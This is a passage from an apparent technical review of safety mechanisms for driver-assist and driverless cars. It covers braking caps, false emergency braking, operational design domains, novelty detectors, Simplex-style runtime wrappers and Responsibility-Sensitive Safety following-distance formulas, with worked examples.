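The rules are moving towards less driver involvement. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that a UNECE working party endorsed amendments in January 2026 that let Level 2 cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. It notes that drivers could also take their hands off the wheel on motorways. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative worried that these systems would come too close to automated driving, and the working party sent the draft on for a vote in June 2026. If drivers have to take hold of the wheel before they can steer, caps that were adequate for hands-on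 driving need to be reconsidered.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) gives software the authority to brake, but not to steer or accelerate. It applies the brakes to avoid or soften an impending crash with something ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Unlike adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates continuously, AEB acts only for a moment. It may brake very hard, however, so its safety depends on acting rarely and briefly.

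A car sometimes has to brake hard to avoid a collision. Braking at 8 m/s², a car doing 50 km/h stops in about 12 metres, ignoring any delay before the brakes engage. At 3.5 m/s², a typical limit for cruise control, it needs almost 28 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car stops in time at 8 m/s² but hits the pedestrian at about 34 km/h if it brakes at 3.5 m/s².

In 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA, published a large American study of automatic emergency braking (AEB). It linked the equipment of individual vehicles to police crash reports and compared how often cars with and without AEB ran into the vehicle in front. To allow for differences in how much and where people drive, the study used crashes in which another vehicle had struck the car from behind as a baseline, since a car's own AEB should have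 little effect on those. AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. The version that detects pedestrians and cyclists reduced the relevant crashes by only 9%.

The study was observational, and people who buy cars with AEB may differ from other drivers in ways that the baseline misses. Even so, an effect this large across so many models is hard to attribute to such differences. The improvement between model years and the weak result for pedestrians indicate that AEB is limited by how reliably it detects in time that it should brake, since its authority over the brakes is much the same in each case.

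### False braking

Braking when nothing is in the way can cause the kind of crash that AEB is meant to prevent. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months, typically at motorway speeds with cruise control or other assistance switched on. The agency knew of no resulting crashes then. The same month it began investigating unwanted emergency braking in Honda cars, where complaints did include collisions and injuries. By 2024 that investigation covered nearly 3 million vehicles.

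These numbers show that false braking reached cars sold in large numbers by more than one manufacturer. They do not give its rate, because many owners never complain, some complaints may describe braking that was justified, and nobody divided the events by the distance driven. comma.ai warns in its documentation page *Limitations* that openpilot's cruise control may occasionally brake when it does not need to. The same page lists toll booths, bridges and large metal plates among the things that can interfere with it.

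The harm from a false alarm depends on the braking cap. For example, two cars are travelling at 108 km/h, 30 metres or one second apart. The front car brakes for no reason for two seconds, then continues at its reduced speed. The driver behind takes two seconds to react, then brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car brakes at 3.5 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 11 metres and the cars don't collide. At 8 m/s², avoiding a collision would take a gap of about 37 metres, so the cars collide.

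Cruise control can therefore tolerate a fair number of false alarms, as long as it brakes gently. AEB has to brake hard to be useful, so it can't rely on a low braking limit for safety. Its designers have to make false alarms rare or cut them short, and both again depend on perception. A runtime safety wrapper that brakes for the main controller has the same problem.

### When the danger is doing nothing

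A cap on steering or braking limits how far a wrong action can go, but it doesn't prevent failures to act and can make them worse. In its list of limitations, comma.ai acknowledges that openpilot may fail to steer around stopped vehicles, construction barriers, children or pedestrians, and may fail to stop in time when the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Some of these failures come from perception. Others come from the caps, because sharp curves can require more steering torque, and abrupt stops more deceleration, than the company allows.

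UNECE defines an imminent collision as one that a car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². A system capped at 3.5 m/s² therefore cannot prevent any such collision by braking, however good its perception is. Regulation 171 deals with this by requiring every car with a Level 2 system to have AEB too, and by forbidding the system to switch off AEB's braking while it is active. comma.ai says that its Tesla version also leaves the car's own emergency braking in place. Two components with different caps can compensate for each other's limits, but the pair still fails if neither detects a pedestrian.

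The openpilot safety model allows failures to act by design. The blog post's advice to developers is "Remember that in a level 2 system, doing nothing is always a safe option." The reasoning is that the driver is responsible for everything the system leaves undone. The rule is a coherent way to divide work between a person and a machine, but it overstates how safe doing nothing is on the road.

A car following a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres at 108 km/h needs a lateral acceleration of 0.9 m/s². If the steering assistance stops and the wheels straighten, the car departs from the curve just as if the AI had steered out of the lane at 0.9 m/s² on a straight road, and it reaches the edge after 1.4 seconds. On a bend that requires 3 m/s², it takes 0.8 seconds, so losing the assistance there is as dangerous as the worst steering command the cap allows. UNECE's rules reflect this danger: at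 the limits of its ability a system must avoid a sudden loss of steering support, and after a fault it should reduce its assistance gradually where that is safe.

Drivers may also come to expect help with tasks that look easy. *Evaluating Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* reports that performance in its tests was worst in seemingly simple scenarios, such as detecting a lane departure, and warns that over-the-air updates may introduce hidden problems. An update that leaves the capping code alone would not change the cap, but it might change how well the car detects that it is leaving its lane.

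Inaction is unsafe in a driverless car, because nobody is there to brake if the system fails to see a child, and a car that stops steering at speed will crash. Authority limits can still rule out violent manoeuvres, but something else has to ensure that the car steers and brakes when it must.

### Dangerous commands within the cap

Even a gentle command can kill someone who is close to the car. If a cyclist is riding half a metre from the side of the car, steering towards them with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² closes the gap in one second. If a car is waiting at a crossing with a pedestrian two metres in front of it, it can reach them in 1.6 seconds by accelerating at 1.5 m/s², well within the range drivers normally use to pull away. The capping software would pass both commands, because it has no information about cyclists or pedestrians.

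Engineers could lower the caps until these cases became harmless too, but the car would hardly be able to move. The alternative is to add conditions. For instance, UNECE forbids assisted lane changes into lanes meant for oncoming traffic, and forbids any manoeuvre when the system detects a risk of collision in its path. These rules are sensible but offer a weaker kind of assurance than the 3 m/s² figure. Unlike a clamp on steering, which holds whatever the network outputs, a ban on steering towards a detected cyclist works only if the car has detected the cyclist.

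Restricting where a system may operate can avoid some dangerous situations without relying on the AI to recognise them. The 2018 version of Regulation 79 allowed drivers to activate assisted lane changes only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The car had to confirm the type of road by at least two independent means. On such a road, a car that mistakenly moves half a metre to the left is much less likely to hit a cyclist or an oncoming lorry.

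## Limiting the conditions in which the AI may operate

Some rules restrict where a car may perform a manoeuvre, regardless of how it steers. For example, a rule may allow assisted lane changes only on roads without cyclists. The full set of such restrictions is the system's operational design domain (ODD). *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the usual definition of an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent.

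An operational design domain (ODD) restricts the conditions in which the AI may operate, unlike an authority limit, such as a steering cap, which restricts its commands wherever the car is. For example, an ODD might confine the AI to motorways in daylight without capping its steering. Enforcing that restriction requires information about the outside world.

Engineers often write an ODD as a tree, with broad categories such as weather and road infrastructure at the top and specific features further down. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses one such scheme from ISO 34503. The permitted range for a single condition is often obvious, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) warns that how conditions interact can be almost impossible to define beforehand.

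Suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h in mist can detect obstacles up to 80 metres ahead and starts braking half a second after one appears. On a dry road, braking at 6 m/s², it stops within 65 metres. On a wet road, at 4 m/s², it needs 91 metres. An operational design domain (ODD) that lists 90 km/h, wet roads and 80 metres of visibility as separate permitted values therefore allows a combination in which the car cannot stop in time.

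### Narrow and wide domains

As a hypothetical example of a narrow ODD, the National Academies committee describes a Level 4 system that operates only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. Waymo's robotaxis have a much wider ODD. In an August 2026 statement to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) lists freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits. The service also has a geographical boundary, which Waymo publishes as a map. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an extension of the northern part in November 2025.

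An AI restricted to freeways would rarely encounter pedestrians, oncoming traffic or traffic lights, so its engineers would have fewer hazards to handle. They would still have to account for pedestrians, because people walk on freeways after breakdowns and during roadworks, and hitting a pedestrian at freeway speed is more likely to be fatal.

A narrow ODD also reduces the number of situations to test. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, built in a driving simulator. The team kept its ODD as small as they could: single-lane country roads, clear daytime weather, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. Six test variables, such as the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle, still gave 2,430 combinations, from which the team chose 25 scenarios that covered every pair of values.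 Adding three levels of light and four kinds of weather would raise the total to 29,160. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) suggests that a less automated system with a narrower role may be the more practical product for this reason.

A narrow operational design domain (ODD) does not shorten the mileage test. The 275 million failure-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated depend only on the target fatality rate, not on the variety of roads. Motorways usually have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so showing that a car matches human drivers there would take even more miles. But limiting the car to a few kinds of road does make the test miles resemble the miles it will later drive.

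### Enforcing the boundary

Exponent points out that a Level 4 system itself has to stay inside its ODD. It can check some conditions with simple instruments, but has to interpret the scene to check others.

1. **Location.** The car compares its satellite position with a stored map of approved roads. It has to allow for position errors, which could place it on a parallel road, and it has to look ahead, so that a driver who has to take over gets enough notice before the approved road ends.
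2. **Speed.** Wheel sensors measure it, and the system refuses to switch on above its limit.
3. **Light.** The date, time and position determine the height of the sun. A light sensor adds tunnels and dark storm clouds.
4. **Weather.** A windscreen sensor can detect rain, but fog, snow on the road and standing water usually require a camera and a learned classifier.
5. **Familiarity.** A novelty detector estimates whether the input resembles the data on which engineers trained the network.

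The fifth check is for situations inside the ODD that the network's training did not cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes this gap. A car can be on an approved road on a clear day and still meet something its network cannot handle.

If any check fails, the system should refuse to start or, if it is already driving, bring the car to a minimal risk condition. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks this down for automated trucks that drive between depots. Engineers have to show that the truck classifies each condition correctly, recognises when those conditions put it outside the ODD, and then carries out the right manoeuvre. After release, they can keep measuring errors such as how often the truck fails to notice snowfall. If it does so more often than they assumed, they have to reconsider their risk estimate.

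Fleet operators can also check the weather centrally. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during heavy rain and flooding on 18 November 2026, according to *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026). By then, one robotaxi had already stopped in the middle of a flooded road and another was stranded at a junction, according to footage described in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026). In April, a Waymo car had driven onto a submerged road in Texas and been swept into a creek, which led to a recall of almost 4,000 vehicles.

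Five days after the November suspension, Waymo paused the service again, this time ahead of a forecast storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). A pause based on a forecast does not require any car to recognise deep water, but it cancels many trips that would have been safe.

### When a learned component detects the boundary

The National Academies committee objects that if a car relies on a learned component to detect the edge of its ODD, the car will misjudge that edge whenever the component errs. If its classifier misses fog, for example, the car will keep driving even though its designers ruled out driving in fog.

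To train such a detector, engineers try to collect examples of every way a car can leave the ODD, then choose a threshold that catches nearly all departures without too many false alarms. The committee considers this detector easier to evaluate than a novelty detector, and recommends that independent teams specify and collect the test data. But the detector shares the novelty detector's main weakness, which is that nobody can check before deployment whether the examples resemble what cars will encounter later.

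Suppose a car meets dense fog once every 10,000 kilometres and its detector misses 5% of cases in testing. The car would then, on average, drive into fog without detecting it once every 200,000 kilometres. If fog on its actual routes looks different from the fog in testing and the detector misses half of it, this would happen every 20,000 kilometres. The pre-release test results would be the same in both cases. The detector may also share a camera with the main controller, so a dirty lens or low sun impairs both at once.

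Using a second learned detector to supervise the first leaves the same problem unsolved for the second. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* excludes neural novelty detectors from its method because each would need an ODD of its own. For example, a fog detector trained on daytime images needs something else to determine whether it is day.

Limits on time, speed and location are easier to check than limits on weather or unfamiliar objects, because a car can check them with clocks, wheel sensors and satellite receivers. These instruments can fail too, but engineers can specify what they should measure and test them against it. Designers can therefore define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the AI may operate, using limits that simple instruments can detect. A rule that restricts the AI to daytime on certain roads is easier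 to enforce than one that excludes dense fog, though it does not keep the car out of fog.

### The SMIRK experiment

SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, illustrates the potential benefits and drawbacks of a novelty detector. When radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, compresses that part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder learned to do this from the training images, it should reconstruct familiar things more accurately than unfamiliar ones. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, the system treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake for it.

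Borg and colleagues wanted to prevent the system from braking for objects that are not pedestrians, and used simple shapes such as cones and pyramids to provoke this error. They tested the system on two sets of simulated images, using pedestrian figures and shapes that had not appeared in training. A separate team ran the second test. The table gives the results for objects within 80 metres.

| | False detections without / with novelty detector | Missed pedestrians without / with novelty detector |
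|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 105,588 images | 444 / 13 | 173 / 193 |
| Independent test, 158,066 images | 330 / 23 | 210 / 2,972 |

The autoencoder rejected every simple shape in both tests. It also made the system miss more pedestrians, only 20 more in the developers' test but 2,762 more in the independent test. Borg and colleagues' breakdown by type of pedestrian shows that 2,546 of those 2,762, or 92%, were images of a male construction worker. The networks had trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder correctly flagged the worker as unfamiliar, but rejecting those images meant missing a pedestrian.

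All the additional misses were also within 50 metres, where there is least time to brake. SMIRK never rechecks an object it has rejected, so one bad image can cancel braking for the rest of the approach. Even so, it missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres, below its required maximum of 7%. In 25 complete simulated runs with a pedestrian, it braked every time as soon as the radar gave a warning, and it avoided 23 collisions.

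Rejecting the worker is harmful because of how SMIRK responds to an anomaly. Borg and colleagues reasoned that a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can hardly counteract unwanted emergency braking. That reasoning fails in a driverless car. The National Academies committee recommends a more cautious response to uncertainty, in which the car slows down, gets a better view and gives plenty of room to any unfamiliar object that looks capable of moving.

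The experiment took place entirely in a simulator that contained only what the team put in it. The system rejected every cone and pyramid, but this is weak evidence that it would also reject mattresses, escaped horses or overturned trailers.

### Newer detectors

Recent systems do better on more realistic material. *LARAD* (2026) presents a detector that marks unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel, and tests it on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark of road photographs. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, the detector wrongly flagged 2.51% of the normal ones. Two methods published in 2025 wrongly flagged 4.7% and 4.9%, but one from 2024 flagged only 1.98%. On the benchmark's separate test of obstacles on the road, the two 2025 methods had already reduced this rate to 0.1% or less.

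These figures do not directly measure how often a car would raise an alarm on the road. In a two-megapixel image, 2.5% is about 50,000 pixels, and further software has to decide which of them form an object that matters. A camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector that raised a false alarm on one image in 10,000 would interrupt the drive more than three times an hour.

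*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines a function monitor with an anomaly monitor and tests both in a real car, a Volkswagen ID.3. The function monitor compares the outputs of several perception networks within a zone around the car that grows with its speed, and raises an alarm if the networks disagree too much about an object's class, distance or size. The anomaly monitor, a novelty detector, looks for scenes unlike the training data, including familiar objects that behave oddly, such as a cyclist doing a wheelie.

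In one of the car park tests, the team put a poster of a car on a box in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified it as a truck, the laser-scanner network did not recognise a vehicle, and the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. The full design excludes a faulty network by majority vote, but two networks that disagree cannot produce a majority, so stopping was the sensible response.

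In the other test, a person lay in the road. The training data contained pedestrians but none lying down, and the anomaly monitor, which used only the camera, stopped the car. The team then retrained the perception network on the recorded scene. On the second run, the network recognised the person and the anomaly monitor raised no alarm, so stopping for someone lying in the road now depended on the ordinary driving system.

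Aslam and colleagues present these tests as qualitative demonstrations. They report no rates of missed anomalies or false alarms, and they have not yet tested the planned switch to a simpler perception system that doesn't use AI. The tests show that such monitors can run in a car and stop it, but not how reliably they would do so in traffic.

### An unforeseen situation inside the ODD

In early November 2026, a Waymo car on a Bay Area freeway appeared to try to get past a police traffic break, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). In a traffic break, police cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back all the vehicles behind them. Anderson reports that officers had to swerve in front of the robotaxi to stop it.

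Waymo may well have planned for traffic breaks, but suppose another carmaker had not. The car is on an approved road, at a permitted speed, in clear daylight, so the first four checks pass. A novelty detector that examines single images may also pass the scene, because the police cars and lane markings look familiar and only the way the police cars move is unusual.

A detector that follows movement over time has a better chance of noticing police cars weaving across a freeway. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proposes tracking how far other road users depart from the paths the car predicted for them, and the weaving should produce large errors. But reducing false alarms generally makes such a detector slower to respond, and a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres every second. Even a prompt alarm would show only that the car's predictions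 were failing, not that it had to stay behind the police.

Construction zones are a different problem because they are foreseeable. A carmaker can formally exclude them from the ODD, but their locations change, so the car needs either an up-to-date list of closures or perception that recognises them. KQED reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 in the same week as the traffic break, although restrictions and corrective measures had followed similar incidents in May.

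The California DMV responded by banning Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Software can enforce this kind of restriction using a map, without having to recognise traffic cones. But the restriction rules out safe freeway trips along with dangerous ones, and it came only after the incidents.

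Shrinking the ODD in this way can prevent a known problem from recurring, but it cannot exclude a situation that nobody has listed. For those situations, the car needs a check on its planned actions, such as whether its path leads into a space that another vehicle is about to occupy. This check can work even if nobody who designed the system knew about traffic breaks.

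## How a runtime wrapper decides when to take over

A wrapper that checks the main controller's planned actions has to decide, many times a second, whether to let the next command through. If it intervenes too late, the fallback cannot prevent the crash, but if it intervenes too early, the car brakes when nothing is wrong and the drivers behind have to react. The usual rule for when to intervene comes from factory control in the 1990s.

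### Simplex

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex, an architecture for replacing control software while a plant keeps running. Factories avoided such changes because a single bug could halt production. In one anecdote, a research department had improved yield and quality in a pilot plant, but the line manager did not want to install the new process because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production completely.

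Plants with strict reliability requirements already ran the same software on several computers and followed the majority. This protects against broken hardware but does not help with new software. If only a minority of the computers receive an upgrade, the others outvote them and nothing improves. If a majority receive it and it contains a bug, the system fails.

Simplex gives the programs unequal roles instead. The new software controls the plant while a monitor watches the plant's physical state. If the new software drives the plant towards a dangerous state, an older, trusted controller takes over. The two controllers may issue different commands, as long as both meet the same safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare the trusted controller to an airliner's oxygen mask, which works less well than a pressurised cabin but keeps passengers alive.

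In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the controller while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in chip manufacturing.

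A runtime safety wrapper for a car has the same parts as Simplex, but a learned main controller replaces the new plant software. The idea carries over because Simplex never required anyone to know what was wrong with the new software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still proposes a Simplex layer as the last line of defence around learned controllers.

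*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to verify, but checking that a million items are in order takes only 999,999 comparisons. If the check fails or the fast program runs late, a slow but proven program sorts the items instead. A small piece of verified code also ensures that the fast program can only rearrange the items, not alter or delete them.

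Driving has no equivalent test, because nobody can write down the correct steering command for every traffic scene. Sha's solution is to accept a command of unknown quality if the simple controller could still handle the resulting state. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight control software should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, derived from the 747, can stabilise.

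Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not corrupt or delay the simple controller. For a car, this is the freedom from interference that ISO 26262 requires.

### Doer and checker

Car engineers often call this arrangement doer/checker. The doer, which is the main controller, plans a trajectory (the car's path and speed over the next few seconds), and the checker tests it before it reaches the steering and brakes. The Autonomous (2021), an industry initiative on the safety of automated driving, proposed that its members agree on a common trajectory format and list of checks. Its example checks were whether a trajectory leads to a collision, makes the car unstable, leaves the lane or breaks the speed limit.

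The design appeals to carmakers because ISO 26262 lets them divide an ASIL between the checker and the doer. They can put the strictest requirements on the checker and develop the doer to a lower level, provided that one fault cannot disable both. The checker's rules are short enough to specify in full.

The simplest checker only blocks bad output, but a moving car also needs a safe alternative ready at every moment. Designers can provide one by having the checker accept a new trajectory only if it ends with a checked way to stop, and store the last trajectory that passed. If the next trajectory fails the check, the car follows the stored one to a stop.

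### The switching rule

A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from it, can keep the car safe from then on. The monitor should let a command through only if the car will still be in a recoverable state when the fallback next has a chance to act. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives this as a formula for the command that reaches the machine:

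u_act = u_des if φ(x) ∈ C, otherwise u_b.

Here x is the current state, u_des is the main controller's command, φ(x) is the predicted state after one control period of that command, C is the set of permitted states, and u_b is the fallback's command. C must contain only recoverable states, meaning those from which the fallback can still keep the car safe. A car heading towards a wall one metre away at 100 km/h is not in a recoverable state, because no fallback can prevent the crash.

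If the car starts in a recoverable state, the rule keeps it from ever entering a state from which the fallback cannot save it. At each check, either the main controller's command leads to another recoverable state, or the fallback takes over while the current state is still recoverable.

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback can brake at 4 m/s². The car needs 78 metres to stop, so with no delay the monitor would have to act at that distance from the obstacle. If half a second passes before the brakes take effect, the car covers another 12.5 metres and the monitor has to act at 91 metres. If the main controller might also accelerate at 2 m/s² during that half second, the distance rises to 97 metres. A fallback that can brake at 6 m/s² would reduce it to 69 metres.

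This calculation doesn't depend on the quality of the neural network. A network that drives well gets the same boundary as one that drives badly, though it will reach that boundary less often. Engineers can bring the boundary closer with better brakes or a faster computer, but not with better training data.

The wrapper's decision does depend on how much harm the main controller can do before the fallback acts. Engineers can set a bound on this with an authority limit, so they don't have to work it out by studying the network. Capping the network's acceleration at 2 m/s² justifies the 2 m/s² assumed in the example.

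The delay has to include the time it takes for a sensor to measure the scene, the monitor to compute, a message to reach the brakes, and the brakes to build up pressure. Engineers need the longest total time these steps could take. If the steps average 0.3 seconds but occasionally take 0.6, a wrapper whose boundary is based on the average will sometimes take over too late.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, applied the rule to an inverted pendulum controlled by a small neural network. Four measurements describe the pendulum's state: the angle of the rod, the angle of the arm that carries it, and how fast each is changing. The monitor combines them into a single number, xᵀPx, where x lists the four measurements and P is a matrix the team computed in advance from the simple controller's behaviour. A value below 1 means the simple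 controller can still bring the rod back upright. P does not depend on the network, so the same check works with any network.

When the number reaches 1, the simple controller takes over and keeps control until the number falls below 0.1. Without this gap, control could switch rapidly back and forth. The monitor also checks that the network's output is fresh, because late output can be as bad as wrong output. In 10,000 measurements, the longest round trip through the network took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the limit of 4.

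The monitor checks the pendulum's present state instead of the predicted state the rule calls for, so a bad command could in principle carry the rod past the point of recovery between two checks. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction to save computing time and because their boundary was already conservative, and they never saw the problem occur. They also tested points along the boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5% and found none from which the simple controller failed, though they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

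### A safe following distance

On the road, the boundary also depends on what other drivers do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which was developed at the supplier Mobileye and turns assumptions about other drivers' behaviour into formulas. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. On a busy motorway with cars on every side, for example, it cannot stop another car from steering into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

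The model formalises five rules of ordinary driving. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way. They should take care where visibility is limited and avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

For the rule about the car in front, RSS assumes that the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it ever will. The car behind keeps accelerating until its response begins, then brakes with the deceleration it can count on. The smallest safe gap is the difference between their stopping distances:

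d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v, the speed of the car behind, which is the one with the wrapper
- u, the speed of the lead car
- ρ, the delay before the car behind starts to brake
- a, the most it might accelerate during that delay
- b, the braking it can be sure of achieving afterwards
- B, the hardest the lead car is assumed to brake

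The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers during the delay. By then it may be travelling at v + aρ, and the third term is its braking distance from that speed. The last term subtracts the distance the lead car covers before it stops. The formula holds if b does not exceed B, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or after both cars have stopped.

Suppose v is 25 m/s, u is 20 m/s, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The car behind covers 12.75 metres during the delay, then needs another 84.5 metres to stop from 26 m/s. The lead car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 72 metres.

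If the gap falls below d, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response". The car may accelerate by no more than a during the delay, then must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped while the gap is still too small, it must not start moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the one in front, provided that the lead car does not brake harder than B or reverse. The proof holds because no collision can happen while the gap is safe, and d is defined so that the proper response prevents one after the gap becomes unsafe.

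The same switching rule applies here. Gaps of at least d are recoverable, braking at b is the fallback, and the main controller may take any other action while the gap is large enough. The calculation also takes little computation, because the wrapper can work out the car's maximum allowed acceleration separately for each nearby vehicle and apply the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for two cars travelling in the same direction, and a related rule for cars approaching each other in the same lane.

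For approaching cars, the safe distance is the sum of both stopping distances. If each is travelling at 20 m/s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during a 0.5-second delay and then brakes at 4 m/s², they need about 131 metres between them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car on its proper side brake more gently than the one driving the wrong way, which increases the distance further.

### What a stronger guarantee costs

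The table shows how the safe gap changes with the assumptions. In each case, the car behind is travelling at 25 m/s, the lead car at 20 m/s, and a is 2 m/s².

| Delay ρ | Own assured braking b | Lead car's hardest braking B | Safe gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 72 m | 2.9 s |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 92 m | 3.7 s |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 44 m | 1.8 s |
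| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 64 m | 2.6 s |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | unlimited | 97 m | 3.9 s |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds about 4 metres to the required gap. The car travels 2.5 metres in that time, and the rest allows for the possibility that it is gaining speed, which would lengthen its braking distance. Raising the assured braking from 4 to 6 m/s² has the largest effect, shortening the gap by 28 metres. Whether a carmaker can assume 6 m/s² depends on the tyres and the road. If the wrapper is set to 6 but the car achieves only 4 on a wet road, the wrapper will permit a gap that is 28 metres too short.

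The cautious values are impractical in traffic. Many drivers learn to keep a two-second gap, which is 50 metres at this speed, so other cars will often move into the 72 metres the wrapper requires. Suppose one merges 40 metres ahead at a steady 20 m/s. An ordinary driver could slow down at 1 m/s² and match its speed with 27 metres to spare. Under RSS with the values in the first row, the gap is dangerous. Even if the car doesn't accelerate during the half-second delay, it then has to brake at 4 m/s² for about 1.5 seconds, slowing from 90 to 68 km/h before the gap is safe again.

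If the main controller was already slowing down sensibly, this is a false intervention, and it may also surprise the driver behind. The wrapper cannot simply wait to see whether the merging car brakes, because with 40 metres of space and assured braking of only 4 m/s², it could be too late by then.

More optimistic values give smoother driving but a weaker guarantee. Suppose the wrapper permits the 72-metre gap and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The lead car stops in 5 metres less than assumed, and in the worst case the car behind hits it at about 23 km/h. If the lead car runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, it travels almost none of the 25 metres the wrapper assumed it would need to brake, and the car behind could hit it at about 51 km/h unless it brakes harder than its guaranteed 4 m/s².

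In RSS terms, the car behind did nothing wrong in either case, but it still crashed. The proof covers only behaviour that RSS treats as reasonable, and someone has to set the limits of that behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because those values determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others. They also suggest different values for wet, icy and snowy roads. That makes sense for a public rule, but it means the wrapper's mathematics cannot determine how much safety is enough. Treating every lead car as able to stop instantly would remove the assumption about B, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could no longer flow normally.

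### Reachability analysis

A following-distance formula suits one kind of encounter. Reachability analysis is more general. It computes every state the car could reach over the next T seconds, given the uncertainty in its position, its speed and its response to commands. If R is that set and Λ the set of unsafe states, the condition for letting the main controller continue is

R ∩ Λ = ∅,

meaning that the two sets have nothing in common.

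Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, its position is known to within half a metre, and over the next second it could brake at up to 4 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At the end of that second, it will be between 7.5 and 11.5 metres further on. An obstacle 12 metres ahead is therefore outside the set of positions the car could reach in that time.

The car may still be unable to avoid a crash. If it has accelerated, it is doing 12 m/s and needs 18 metres to stop, but has only half a metre left. The condition protects the car only if T is long enough to cover the fallback's whole manoeuvre, or if the monitor also requires every state at the end of T to be recoverable. The car in the RSS example may be doing 26 m/s when it starts to brake at 4 m/s², so it could take 7 seconds to stop, including the delay.

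Other vehicles are harder to handle over such periods. A car in the next lane that can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s² could move 1.5 metres in one second, 6 metres in two and 24 metres in four. If the monitor allows for everything that car could physically do, the places it might occupy soon cover the whole road and the monitor rejects every plan. The monitor therefore needs assumptions about reasonable behaviour here too. It also needs the other vehicles' positions, which is a separate perception problem.

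Exact sets are usually impossible to compute for a system as complicated as a car, so the software computes a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. If the larger set avoids every obstacle, the car will too. If it touches one, the danger may be real or only a result of the approximation, and the software needs more computing time to tell which.

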